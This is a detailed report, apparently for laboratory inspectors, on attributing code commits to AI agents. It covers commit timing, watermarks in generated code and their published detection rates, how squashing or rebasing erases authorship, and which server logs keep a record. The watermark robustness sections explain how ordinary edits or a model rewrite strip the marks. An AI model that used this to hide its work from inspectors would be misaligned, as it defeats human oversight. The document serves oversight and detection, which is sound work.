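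Ghaleb's AgenTag uses 53 measurements of each pull request, four of which concern timing: the hour, the weekday, whether it was a weekend and whether it was between 9:00 and 17:00. Ghaleb doesn't report how well these four distinguish agents by themselves. Without the measurements of text length and formatting style, AgenTag could still tell the five agents apart with a weighted F1 of 0.762. But the remaining measurements also included the structure of the code and the shape of the change, so timing may have contributed little.

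An inspector could instead look for a sudden jump in a project's activity. Khosravani and Mockus compared 11 projects before and after they adopted OpenHands. One was a copy of OpenHands, and the other ten all sped up. Nine of those ten had commits before adoption, and their combined total rose from 270 before to 1,841 after. But the agent's own account made at most 360 of the later commits, so most of the increase came from other accounts, perhaps those of people or agents that left no marker. Five of the nine had six commits or fewer before adoption, and new projects often speed up anyway.

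The jump could also be brief. Four projects with longer histories together had 66 commits in the month before adoption, 387 in the month after and only 7 in the fifth month, although the archive's coverage of recent commits was incomplete.

The results for Aider showed increases in five projects and decreases in three. These results are even harder to interpret because the researchers sampled at most 100 commits per author. In six of the eight projects, the "before" and "after" counts add up to exactly 200, which suggests that the limit affected the results. Khosravani and Mockus present all these comparisons as descriptive, not as estimates of what the agents caused.

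The size of a single commit isn't much help either. In another small sample from the same study, 34% of OpenHands' commits added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of people's.

### Bun: 6,502 commits in 11 days

A large team of agents can leave a much clearer pattern. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Claude and Sumner made 6,502 commits, not counting merges, with up to 695 in an hour and 58 in a minute. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers about a year by hand.

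Sumner also published hourly commit counts. Grouped by hour of the day, the commits have an entropy of 4.25 bits, not far below the 4.58 bits of a perfectly even spread. The longest run of hours without a commit, from 8 p.m. to midnight on 9 May, is short for a night's sleep. Sumner blames the uneven pace on a slow disk setting on the rented server, so a pause in the commits doesn't necessarily mean a person took a break.

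Lines added, number of commits and hours of activity single out different parts of the project. Between noon and 1 p.m. on 4 May, the branch gained 251,616 lines in only three commits. The hour with the most commits came two days later and added 44,000 lines. A busy engineer might manage the 55 commits made on 10 May, but they were spread over all 24 hours.

Volume alone would have shown that software did much of the work, but not that the software was a coding agent. An ordinary conversion program can translate a million lines in minutes, and importing another project's history can add thousands of commits at once. The content of the commits would have been more informative, because many fixed specific errors and some of their messages mentioned the review that had found the bug.

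*Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis on a personal website, tries to separate Sumner's commits from Claude's. It counts 6,667 commits in UTC and 88 in UTC−7, and attributes the 88 to Sumner, working on a Mac. That may be right, but a commit's time zone only shows how the machine was set up. Any commits Sumner made from the server would probably have looked like Claude's, and any that an agent made on the Mac would have looked like Sumner's.

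The page also reports a median gap of nine seconds between commits and treats this as the time Claude needed to write a change. But 64 agents that each committed every ten minutes would also produce a commit about every nine seconds. An inspector would have to separate the commits by agent before judging how fast any agent worked.

Almost all of this evidence is missing from Bun's main branch. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026) reports that Sumner's pull request was squash-merged, which left a single commit. With only one commit, the entropy is zero and there are no gaps between commits to measure. The million added lines would still stand out, though a large import could look similar. GitHub normally credits a squashed commit to whoever opened the pull request, so this one probably lists Sumner as its author.

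An inspector would also need a recent baseline for high commit volume. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports that monthly commits on GitHub rose sixfold in a year, to 7.4 billion. A threshold that seemed high a year ago could now flag many ordinary accounts.

### Guessing where Jia Tan worked

Analysts have also used commit times to guess where somebody lives, with less success. One case involved XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. An account named Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, then added a hidden backdoor in early 2024.

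*Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) counted the time zones in the Jia Tan account's author dates and found 676 dates at UTC+8, which includes China, and 14 at UTC+2 or UTC+3. The 14 matched a place with daylight saving time, so Colomar suggested that the person lived in China and sometimes travelled to work with an intelligence agency, probably Israel's. Four recent committer dates at UTC+2 seemed to support this.

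Two days later, Colomar called those four dates "a red herring". They came from changes by Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, whose own commits used UTC+2. Jia Tan had rebased Collin's changes with the option that copies the author date to the committer date. The same option is a possible explanation for Maya's dates. The correction didn't explain the 14 author dates.

In a reply with the same title, Bachmeyer (2024) ignored the time zones, since they are easy to fake, and looked only at the underlying times. About 85% of Jia Tan's commits fell between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC. Those hours mean different things in different places:

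| Time zone | Local time of the busiest hours |
|---|---|
| UTC−3, such as eastern Brazil | 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. |
| UTC+2, such as Finland in winter | 2 p.m. to 7 p.m. |
| UTC+8, such as China | 8 p.m. to 1 a.m. |

Bachmeyer thought the abrupt stop at 17:00 UTC looked like the end of an office day, and argued that working hours are harder to fake than a time zone. But the same pattern would also fit a volunteer in China who programmed in the evenings. Bachmeyer considered it "probably a weak indicator".

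Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, reports that the malicious commits fell outside the account's usual hours. It suggests that a second person may have used the account, that the usual person was in a hurry, or that a team ran it. Analysts couldn't test these explanations because they didn't know who was behind the account. An inspector at a laboratory could at least interview the staff and check when they were at work.

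Jia Tan's hours wouldn't have ruled out an agent, either. Because 85% of the commits fell within five hours of the day, the entropy of the commit hours can't exceed 3.22 bits, well below the figure for Bun. But an agent whose user started it every afternoon could also have entropy that low.

### Using the server's clock

All these measures depend on dates that users can edit, and even a routine rebase can bunch a week's commits together. The time the server received each push is better evidence because the person pushing doesn't set the server's clock. However, the laboratory may control the server.

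Receipt times show when commits reached the server, which may be long after someone made them. If an engineer works offline for three days and then pushes 30 commits, all 30 have the same receipt time. The inspector should compare receipt times with the dates recorded in the commits. If they agree to within seconds across hundreds of separate pushes, the recorded timing is probably genuine. If the commits arrived in one batch, the receipt time shows only that they existed by then.

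Even accurate commit times may not reveal an agent that commits rarely. If an agent ran experiments all night and committed eleven lines at 9 a.m., the repository would look as though an engineer had just started work. The inspector would have to find the overnight runs in the cluster's log.

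## Would watermarks in generated code help?

An AI agent's code may contain a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the agent's developer added and that someone with the right key can detect. The watermark is in the code itself, so it doesn't depend on the commit's timing or author name, and it remains after a squash merge.

### Counting favoured tokens

The best-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 for ordinary text, adds the watermark as the model writes. A language model scores every possible next token and then picks one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Before each pick, the software that runs the model uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the possible tokens into a favoured group and the rest. It adds a small bonus to the favoured tokens' scores, so the model picks them more often. The division changes with each token,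 so a reader sees nothing odd.

A checker with the key can repeat these divisions and count the favoured tokens. In unmarked code, a known fraction *g* of the tokens should be favoured by chance. If *G* of the *T* tokens are favoured, the test is:

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*T g* (1 − *g*))

The result, *z*, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. With *g* = 0.5, 130 favoured tokens out of 200 give a *z* of about 4.2, and fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked pieces of that length would score so high. But 36 out of 60 give a *z* of only about 1.5, which around 8% of unmarked pieces of that length would reach. An inspector who used 1.5 as the cut-off on 10,000 human commits of 60 tokens each would wrongly flag nearly 800 of them.

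The second piece has a slightly lower proportion of favoured tokens, 60% instead of 65%, but the main problem is that it is short. With 65% of 60 tokens favoured, *z* would still be only 2.3. Many pieces of code are this short. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that human solutions in three standard sets of programming exercises average 57 tokens.

The shortage of free choices in code makes watermarking harder, just as it hampers detectors based on token probabilities. Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, found that models are less certain about names and constants than about keywords, operators and brackets. Where the model is almost sure of the next token, giving the watermark's favoured tokens a small bonus changes nothing, and a large bonus can break the program. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the watermark favoured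 "mean" where the code needed "sum", and the program failed.

### Marking only the free choices

Lee and colleagues designed SWEET to avoid both problems. It adds the bonus only to tokens where the model is sufficiently uncertain, and the checker counts only those tokens. Suppose a change has 100 tokens and the model is sufficiently uncertain at 30 of them. With the watermark, 24 of those 30 are favoured, and half of the other 70 are favoured by chance. Counting all the tokens gives 59 out of 100, for a *z* of 1.8. Counting only the uncertain ones gives 24 out of 30, for a *z* of 3.3.

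On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, SWEET detected 83.5% of watermarked solutions with a false-positive rate below 5%. The share of programs that passed their tests fell slightly, from 33.4% to 32.6%. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems closer to a laboratory's work, SWEET detected only 38.4%, and the pass rate fell from 26.3% to 23.7%.

The checker needs to know where the model had a choice, which normally means running the same model on the code. At a laboratory, that could require access to an unreleased model. A smaller related model worked almost as well in one of Lee and colleagues' tests. Detection got worse without the original prompt, which an inspector often wouldn't have.

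Later tests of SWEET are much less encouraging. Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, found that SWEET detected 87.2% of a model's answers to HumanEval when they included comments and explanations, but only 16.5% when they contained only code. Much of the watermark was in the English, and a model's explanation of its code usually doesn't reach the repository. Their own scheme detected 34.8% of the code-only answers. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MATRIX*, measured SWEET's detection rates at 32.3% and 41.5% on two sets of exercises.

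The researchers who ran these tests were promoting a rival scheme and may not have tuned SWEET as carefully as its designers did. But STONE, a similar scheme, also did poorly when Choi, Gao and Duan tested it in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), after fixing three errors in its published software. It detected only 42.8% of marked code at a false-positive rate of 1%, despite a respectable AUC of 0.869.

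The most recent work tries to get a stronger watermark signal from each token the model can freely choose. Yu and colleagues' scheme checks the programming language's grammar before adding a bonus, so it never favours a token that would cause a syntax error, and it gives names and constants a larger bonus than keywords. In all their tests, it balanced detection and working code better than six other schemes. The tests used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those a leading laboratory would use. A more capable model may put more of its probability on a single next token, which would leave less room for a watermark.

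### Choosing between equivalent programs

Another approach is to mark the code after the model writes it. A programmer can write the same test as "a < b" or "b > a", and call a variable "num_val" or "NumVal". A marking program uses a secret key to choose between such forms throughout the finished code, and a checker reads the choices back. This needs no access to the model, so it works on code from any source.

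Nie et al. and Choi et al. both combine variable names with equivalent forms, and both report almost perfect detection on unedited code. The weakness is again the amount of code needed. The scheme from Choi et al. stores 24 bits plus at least 8 for error correction. Each variable supplies 2 bits, and each place with a choice of form supplies 1. The shortest files in their tests averaged about 42 lines. If Maya's eleven lines contain three variables and four such places, they can hold only 10 of the 32 or more bits required.

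Supposedly equivalent forms can also behave differently in the software that AI laboratories write. One pair in the 24-bit scheme is "x = x + 1" and "x += 1". These do the same thing when x is an ordinary number, but when x is an array of model parameters, the first typically creates a new array while the second changes the existing one, which can affect other parts of the program that use it. Choi and colleagues checked that every marked file was still valid Python, but that check wouldn't catch such a change. A laboratory would reasonably want much more testing before letting a marking program edit its training code.

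### Marks that carry an identity

A watermark that shows only that a model wrote the code would be of limited use at a laboratory with dozens of agents. A multi-bit watermark can also encode an identity, such as the model's name. Using more bits reduces false positives too, since an unmarked file would match a given 4-bit identity by chance about once in 16 times, but a given 24-bit identity only about once in 16.8 million.

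*CodeIP* (Guan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) embeds a message of up to 20 bits in code as the model writes it, by making the favoured tokens depend on the message. The checker tries every possible message and returns the one that fits best. It recovered the right message about 95% of the time from 200-token pieces, and less often from shorter ones. Unmarked code would also have a best-fitting message, so the checker would need a minimum score to tell marked code from unmarked. On HumanEval, *SynMark* (2026), a newer scheme of this type, recovered more bits and produced more working programs than the other watermarking schemes it was tested against.

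The original results for the main designs, before anyone edits the code, are:

| Scheme | What it marks | Detection | False positives | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET (2023) | Free token choices | 83.5% on HumanEval | Under 5% | Pass rate fell from 33.4% to 32.6% |
| CodeIP (2024) | Token choices, up to 20 bits | About 95% of messages recovered | Returns a message for any code | Measured by similarity to reference code, without running tests |
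| MATRIX (2026) | Names and equivalent forms | 99.2% on average | Up to 3.1% | Pass rate fell by at most 0.14 points |
| Choi and colleagues (2026) | Names and equivalent forms, 24 bits | 100% of 1,750 files | None in 1,750 files | All files remained valid Python |

MATRIX's detection rate leaves out programs that were too short or simple to mark. When Nie and colleagues tried a longer, 7-bit watermark on 760 programs, only 361 had enough places to hold it.

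A watermark can also cover a whole repository. *Blind Watermarking of Software Repositories via Module Placement* (2026) describes a way to store 64 bits in the arrangement of a project's modules. Thousands of edits inside files left every bit intact, though the tests didn't include renaming files. Such a mark could help show that a repository had been copied from a particular laboratory, but it can't show who made an individual commit.

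### What ordinary editing does to a mark

Code rarely stays as the model wrote it. Most projects run a formatting program, people rename things, and a second agent may revise the first one's work. MATRIX coped well with everything except the second model:

| Change after marking | Marked code that MATRIX still detected |
|---|---|
| Automatic reformatting | 97–100% |
| Renaming variables | 96–99% |
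| Refactoring by an ordinary program | 92–98% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4o | 51–54% |

Other schemes lose more. In Lee and colleagues' own test, SWEET's AUC fell to about 0.8 when they renamed every variable. After renaming eight variables in code marked with the 24-bit scheme, Choi and colleagues recovered the identity from 97.6% of medium-length files that had extra error correction, but from only 1.6% of the shortest files, which had less. SrcMarker, an early scheme described in *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (2023), kept more than 75% of its bits in Java after moderate changes, where guessing would get 50%.

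Test conditions can matter as much as the scheme. Nie and colleagues found that an older scheme, ACW, still detected 72% of marked programs after renaming, while Choi and colleagues found that it detected 0%. The results probably differ because Nie's team gave the detector a saved record of where ACW had changed each program. A laboratory could keep such records, but it could just as well record which agent wrote the code.

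A watermark is hardest to preserve when a strong model rewrites the code. The 24-bit mark survived in at most 1.6% of files after any of four capable models refactored them. Choi and colleagues also prove that if a mark exists only in the choice of equivalent forms, and a second model writes a new program from the original program's behavior alone, the new program contains no information about the mark.

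Real models see the old code when they rewrite it and tend to keep parts of it, so some marks partly survive. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, trained a 4-bit scheme on code that models had rewritten. More than 99.7% of working programs still passed their tests after marking. The scheme's AUC was about 0.97 on unedited code and averaged 0.742 across rewrites by five current models. On one of those models' rewrites, it detected 46% of marked programs with a false-positive rate of 4.6%. That is a little below MATRIX's 51–54% against GPT-4o, but the tests used different rewriting models, so they don't show which scheme is better.

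Rewriting could be less of a problem at a laboratory where all the agents use the same key and mark their code as they write it, because an agent that rewrites another's work adds a fresh mark. The mark disappears mainly when a person or a model without a watermark does the rewriting.

People also discard part of what agents write, which can weaken a mark. When Guan and colleagues removed half of each marked piece, the share of messages they could recover from one model's Java code fell from 92% to 71%.

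### Who would have to cooperate?

Whoever runs a model controls any watermark added while it generates code. If a laboratory uses another company's model over the internet, that company can add the watermark, and the laboratory can't simply switch it off. But a leading laboratory mostly uses its own models, including unreleased ones, so an inspector would depend on the laboratory to watermark its models' output. Code from open-weight models, which anyone can download, may have no watermark because users can run the models with software that omits the watermarking step.

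A laboratory can watermark code after an agent writes it, without changing the model. Its server could run each file the agent submits through a marking program. Choi and colleagues' scheme marks a file in less than 0.15 seconds. The laboratory would still have to decide which files count as an agent's, and it might miss files from an agent working under a researcher's name.

An inspector could check whether marking was switched on by testing for the mark in commits that session logs attribute to agents. This would show how often known agent work carried the mark, but it would not cover agents whose sessions nobody logged.

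If only the laboratory has the watermark's key, the inspector has to trust the laboratory's answers. Sharing the key with the inspector makes a leak more likely, and Lee and colleagues warn that anyone who learns the details of a watermark could put it in other text. *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) partly solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the laboratory prove that a mark is present without revealing the secret signature. Choi and colleagues point out that even yes-or-no answers can help someone learn whether a mark is gone, so access to the checker would need limits.

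It is unclear whether any leading developer watermarks the code its models generate. Choi and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that "no deployed watermark meets this need", referring to the need to reliably attribute code to the model that wrote it. That doesn't rule out a weaker watermark or an unannounced one.

### Does the law require it?

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. PPC Land (2026) reports that this duty became binding on 2 August 2026 and that the European Commission published guidelines on it in July. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the final guidelines explicitly exclude source code. They also exclude short outputs and machine-to-machine outputs, so an agent's commit messages would probably be exempt too.

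A separate code of practice, which the European Commission calls a voluntary tool, describes how companies can comply. According to Freshfields, another law firm, the code generally calls for at least two layers of marking but allows one for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that robust methods remain limited even for text. Excluding source code therefore spares developers a duty that would be hard to meet with current techniques.

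China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require labels in file metadata and encourage watermarks, but don't require them. The rules don't mention source code, and it is unclear whether code counts as text. They also apply to services for the public, so a laboratory's internal agents would probably fall outside them. An agreement that relied on watermarks in code would have to require them itself.

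### What a mark would show about a commit

If Maya's eleven lines had a strong mark, a model with that key very probably generated at least some of them. The mark wouldn't show whether an agent worked alone or Maya accepted an autocomplete suggestion, unless the laboratory gave the two tools different identities. It also wouldn't show who chose the research step. Nor would it date the code, since she could have copied it from an older file.

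Failing to detect a watermark is much weaker evidence than detecting one. Suppose agents made 800 of a laboratory's 1,000 commits and marked all of them, and the checker performs as STONE did, with 42.8% detection and 1% false positives. It would flag about 342 agent commits and 2 human ones, so a flag would almost always be right. But it would miss 458 agent commits, which would make up 70% of the 656 commits it didn't flag. If some agents didn't watermark their code, that share would be higher.

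Watermarks are easier to detect across many commits than in one. A single 60-token commit with 36 favoured tokens is weak evidence, but ten such commits together have 360 favoured tokens out of 600, which gives a *z* of 4.9. An inspector could conclude with some confidence that Maya's account had committed marked code, but not which of the ten commits contained it. The checker should count repeated passages only once, because they aren't independent evidence.

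## Can squashed, rebased or filtered history be detected?

A watermark can survive a squash merge, but the merge discards the individual commits, along with the names, dates, signatures and pace of work they record. Squashing is one of several ways to rewrite history, all of which programmers use for ordinary reasons. How much an inspector can find out afterwards depends mostly on whether there is anything older to compare the repository with.

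### Four ways to rewrite history

Suppose that a branch has four commits, A to D. In this graph, a prime mark (') means that Git has made a new version of a commit, with a new ID:

```
Before                            A --- B --- C --- D
Amend D                           A --- B --- C --- D'
Rebase B, C and D onto E          A --- E --- B' --- C' --- D'
Squash B, C and D                 A --- S
Filter out a file added in A      A' --- B' --- C' --- D'
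```

Programmers usually amend a commit to correct its message or add a forgotten file. In the rebase, they move their commits onto E, a commit that a colleague has added in the meantime. In the squash, S replaces all three commits. Filtering applies a single change throughout the history, such as deleting a file that contains a password.

The rebase gives C and D new IDs even if nobody changed their contents, because each commit contains its parent's ID. Rapaport and colleagues call this a "snowball effect".

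Rewriting history is also getting easier. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026) describes an experimental command, "git history", that can reword an old commit or split it in two without touching the programmer's working files. Git's release notes also describe an option to drop a commit and rebuild the later ones without it. The GitHub article describes another new option, which adds a trailer to every commit in a rebase. A laboratory could use it to label old commits as its agents' work, but every labelled commit would get a new ID.

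### Traces in the repository

An inspector can look for several signs of rewriting in the repository itself:

| Trace | Ordinary cause | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Many committer dates within seconds of each other | Rebasing a series of commits | As long as the commits, unless somebody rewrites them again |
| Author date well before the committer date | Rebasing, amending, or applying a change that arrived by e-mail | As long as the commit, unless somebody rewrites it again |
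| Missing signatures | Rewriting signed commits without signing the new versions | As long as the unsigned versions |
| A message that cites a missing commit | Somebody rewrote the cited commit, or it was on another branch | As long as the message, though some filtering programs update the ID |
| The same change under two IDs | Rebasing, or copying a commit to another branch | Until Git deletes one of the copies |
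| Reflog entries for replaced commits | Amending or rebasing | 30 days by default, then until the next cleanup |
| Unreachable commits, which no branch or tag leads to | Amending, rebasing or deleting a branch | At least as long as the reflog lists them |

Commit dates can clearly reveal a rebase. If Maya made 40 commits over three weeks and rebased them on a Friday afternoon, the author dates would still cover three weeks, but the committer dates would probably all fall within a few seconds of each other. A squash merge on a server leaves less evidence, typically one commit with matching author and committer dates.

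The inspector can find the same change under two commit IDs with `git patch-id`, which computes a fingerprint of the changed lines and ignores author names, dates and line numbers. If Maya's eleven lines had the same fingerprint as a commit on an agent's old branch, one would probably be a copy of the other. Squashing breaks this match because the combined change differs from each of its parts, so the inspector would have to compare the squashed commit with the total effect of the old commits.

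Any copy of the repository includes dates, signatures and messages, but a clone, the usual kind of copy, normally leaves out reflogs and unreachable commits. An inspector who wants those should ask for the whole directory, including Git's hidden files, from the machine where the work was done.

### How long Git keeps the old commits

According to Git's manual for version 2.55 (June 2026), reflog entries expire by default after 90 days, or after 30 days if their commits are no longer in the branch's history. Commits that Maya has amended or rebased normally fall under the 30-day limit.

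Git doesn't delete a commit while the reflog lists it. Once the entry is gone, Git can delete the commit if it last wrote or refreshed the stored copy more than two weeks ago. Those two weeks may be over before the reflog entry expires.

Git doesn't delete the old commits until a cleanup runs, so they can last much longer. Many Git commands start a cleanup automatically, but only after enough new data has built up, which could take months in a repository with little activity.

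Recent versions of Git may keep old commits even longer. Since version 2.54, Git's maintenance command has by default merged small storage files gradually and done a full cleanup less often. According to Git's documentation, this method sets unreachable data aside only when it would repack the whole repository anyway. The command still removes expired reflog entries, so an inspector might have to search for old commits that the reflog no longer lists.

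If Maya rebased her eleven-line change on 17 March, the reflog entry could expire on 16 April. An inspector who examined her machine on 1 April would probably find the original commit with its original date. In June, the inspector would be less likely to find it.

Users can set these periods to anything from immediate deletion to "never", so the inspector should read the settings first. Git also keeps an old commit if a tag points to it or if it appears in the machine's own record of where the server's branches used to be.

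### An earlier ID, a working machine or a fresh copy

An inspector who has a commit ID from an earlier date can prove that history has changed. If the latest commit on the main branch on 1 March is no longer part of the branch's history in April, somebody has rewritten the branch. An earlier copy of the repository is better than an ID alone, because the inspector can compare the two versions and see whether the code, an author or a date changed.

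The inspector should record the full commit ID because different commits can share the first few characters, which are often all that programmers use. Kees Cook (2025), a Linux developer, describes making a commit whose ID begins with the same characters as the ID of Linux's first commit.

Even recording full commit IDs won't reveal commits that somebody makes and replaces between two inspections. If an agent made nine commits on Tuesday and a researcher squashed them on Wednesday, an inspector who recorded IDs on Monday and Friday would see one ordinary new commit.

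An inspector with access to the machine where the history was recently rewritten is likely to find traces in the reflog, the unreachable commits and perhaps the shell history, which lists the commands typed there. But an agent may work on a temporary machine that disappears, along with its reflog, when the task ends.

Clumsy rewriting can leave odd dates or missing signatures, but an inspector who has only a fresh copy of the repository may find no trace of a clean rewrite. Rapaport and colleagues note that automated build systems often download a fresh copy each time and so cannot notice a rewrite. Finding no traces in a fresh copy is therefore very weak evidence that the history is original.

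### Thousands of altered commits in a Linux branch

An earlier copy and a working machine can make a large difference when investigating rewritten history, as a 2025 dispute shows. *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions* (Corbet, 2025) describes how Cook asked Linus Torvalds to merge four security-related commits into Linux. Torvalds, who created Linux and Git, noticed that Cook's branch contained altered copies of other people's work.

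One was a merge that listed Torvalds as both author and committer. Its ID began with f8b59a0f90a2, but the real merge's ID began with 9d230d500b0e, according to the complaint that Cook (2025) quotes in a reply. Torvalds thought this looked malicious and asked Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site that hosts Linux development, to disable Cook's account, which he did.

Torvalds (2025) then counted 330 such merges and more than 6,000 copies of other people's commits. The one he examined appeared identical to the original except for some missing signature information. He argued that the rewriting "almost has to be intentional", because a normal rebase would have put Cook's name in the committer field.

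Cook didn't know what had happened, but first guessed that some rebasing had gone wrong around the time a disk failed, and admitted overriding the scripts that normally check a branch before a push. Two hours later, Cook had found the cause in the reflog. The altered commits first appeared after Cook ran b4, a program that can add reviewers' approvals to the messages of existing commits, and the shell history showed the exact command.

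Cook ran that command again on the last good version of the branch. It finished in under four seconds and produced the same wrong commit IDs. Because a commit's ID depends on all the earlier history, the match showed that this one command could account for all the altered commits behind those IDs, which was much stronger evidence than Cook's word.

The IDs could match because b4 had kept the old committer dates. An ordinary rebase uses the current time, which would have given the second run different IDs. Keeping the dates also removed the usual signs of a rewrite, which Torvalds called "just plain lying" by the tool. He noticed because he could compare the branch with the original commits. Someone with only a fresh copy of Cook's branch would have had little reason for suspicion.

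The program had warned that it would change 39 commits, but Cook missed the warning and force-pushed the result. Ryabitsev (2025), who also maintains b4, accepted part of the blame. He was "100% convinced" that there was no malicious intent and restored the account. Torvalds merged a corrected version on 1 June, a day after the complaint. Ryabitsev also promised to add a check to stop b4 from rewriting commits that somebody else had committed.

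Brauner (2025), another Linux maintainer, reported that b4 had caused the same problem "multiple times" before and that test merges usually caught it.

### Comparing snapshots of 111 million repositories

Rapaport and colleagues measured how common rewriting is by comparing earlier and later copies of public repositories. The copies came from Software Heritage, an archive that periodically visits public repositories and keeps what it finds, even if the owner later rewrites the history. The August 2024 data covered 111 million Git repositories that the archive had visited at least twice.

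For each branch, they compared every snapshot with the next one to find commits that had disappeared. They call the oldest missing commits root causes. In the graph of the rebase above, B is the root cause, and C and D are part of the snowball.

They found alterations in 1.22 million repositories, or 1.1% of those they examined. Their other figures use two different units:

| Unit | Total | Breakdown |
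|---|---|---|
| Observed alterations, over all branches | 12.5 billion | 37.57% on pull request branches, 11.39% on main branches, 9.56% on branches of Renovate, a bot that updates packages |
| Root-cause commits | 8.72 million | 76.8% with changes to files, 13.3% with changes only to details such as names, dates or messages, 9.9% found only on a different branch |

Most of the 12.5 billion presumably comes from the snowball effect. They can't all be separate decisions to rewrite something, because that would be about 10,300 decisions per affected repository. The number of root-cause commits, about seven per affected repository, is a much more plausible count of decisions.

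Altered histories were more common in popular projects, occurring in about 3.3% of GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars, compared with 0.3% of those with no more than one. A busy laboratory might be more like the popular projects, though stars are a poor guide to how a private company works.

All these rates are minimums, because the archive misses anything pushed and replaced between two visits and counts several rewrites between visits as one. Rapaport and colleagues had no separate category for squashing, so their results don't show how often it hid an author. Their data are from before coding agents became common, and the rate may have changed since.

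The researchers also built GitHistorian, a program that looks up a repository's address in a database of these alterations. It lists the altered commits, the kind of change and the files involved, and it can run automatically whenever a user downloads new commits. It wouldn't work on a laboratory's private repository, because the public archive has no copies of it. But inspectors could use the same method if they took regular snapshots, and daily snapshots would miss much less than monthly ones.

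### Squashing can mislabel both people and agents

Rewriting history can change who gets the credit even if nobody wants to hide anything. Suppose Maya makes two commits on a branch and an agent makes three, each with a Claude trailer. If Maya squash-merges the branch and the new message keeps a trailer, the agent seems to have helped with everything, including the lines Maya wrote alone. If the message has no trailer, all the work looks like hers.

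Horikawa and colleagues note that agents' markers are often on the pull request and not on the individual commits. In that case, even an ordinary merge can leave the main branch without a marker. A squash can occasionally help identify an agent, because the template in many of Copilot's commit messages comes from squash merges. Squashing then removes the separate commits but leaves a sign of the agent.

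An inspector who discovers a rewrite should therefore be slow to infer a motive. Some laboratories may squash every pull request to keep the main branch readable, in which case squashing would not help distinguish honest changes from dishonest ones. Bots such as Renovate rewrite their own branches automatically. People also rewrite history to remove passwords and keys. Rapaport and colleagues found that files with names typical of such secrets had disappeared from the histories of about 75,000 repositories.

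A rewrite would deserve more attention if it broke the laboratory's own rules (for example, a force-push to a main branch that normally forbids them), affected only changes to the learning algorithm, or happened just after inspectors announced a visit. Even then, the inspector should ask for the reflog and try to reproduce the rewrite before making an accusation, because even Git's creator was nearly certain that the accident in the Linux case was deliberate.

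A laboratory could avoid much of this trouble by tagging the last commit on each branch before squashing it. The main branch would stay tidy, and the tag would stop Git from deleting Maya's two commits and the agent's three.

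## Which records survive when history is rewritten?

If nobody tagged the old commits, an inspector can turn to outside records, meaning evidence about a repository that its users can't edit. Rewriting history replaces commits in the repository but doesn't change what other systems recorded when they received the old ones. These records begin with the first push, so if an agent makes nine commits on Maya's machine and she squashes them before pushing, no server receives the original nine.

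### What the hosting server logs

When Maya pushes, the server checks her credentials, moves the branch and can log both steps. For companies that run GitHub on their own machines, GitHub's *Viewing push logs* lists what administrators can see for each push: the account, the branch, whether it was a force-push, the network address it came from, the program that sent it, and the branch's commit IDs before and after. The earlier ID identifies the commit that a force-push replaced.

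The account in this log is better evidence than a commit's author field because the server checked a key, password or token, but an agent may still have been using Maya's credentials. The network address could help if her agent runs on a different machine from her laptop. Audit logs cover a wider range of actions. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, they show how a user authenticated for actions outside the website, and owners can find everything done with a particular access token. A laboratory that gave each agent its own token could pick out the agents' pushes even under Maya's account.

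How long these entries last depends on who runs the server. GitHub's cloud service keeps most audit log entries for 180 days, but Git events, such as pushes and clones, for only seven. Customers on the Free and Team plans can't view Git events, according to GitHub's *Investigation tools for security incidents*. Larger customers can stream the log to their own storage, but must set this up before the events they want to keep.

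On a company's own GitHub server, audit logs last indefinitely unless an owner chooses a shorter period, according to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. By default, they leave out Git events such as pushes. GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise* says that an owner can add them only after setting a limited retention period, and that GitHub then permanently deletes anything older. A laboratory therefore can't keep pushes in this log forever, though the separate push log may still have them.

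GitLab also keeps push events separate from audit events. A push event contains the account, the branch, and the old and new commit IDs, according to GitLab's *Events API*. GitLab deletes push events after three years, according to its *Contributions calendar*. If somebody pushes many branches at once, GitLab may record only how many there were. GitLab keeps audit events indefinitely, both on its cloud service and on customers' own servers, but its *Audit event types* shows that it doesn't save pushes among them. It only streams pushes to an outside destination, if the customer has set one up.

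GitLab's permanent log can still show preparations for rewriting history. It records changes to the rule that forbids force-pushes on a protected branch, and it shows when an administrator acted as another user. If somebody allowed force-pushes for ten minutes, an inspector could find the change and its reversal years later. According to GitLab's *Audit events*, sessions with GitLab's own agent, Duo, also produce entries with the agent's inputs and outputs. Those entries could directly link an agent to a change, but they don't cover other companies' agents.

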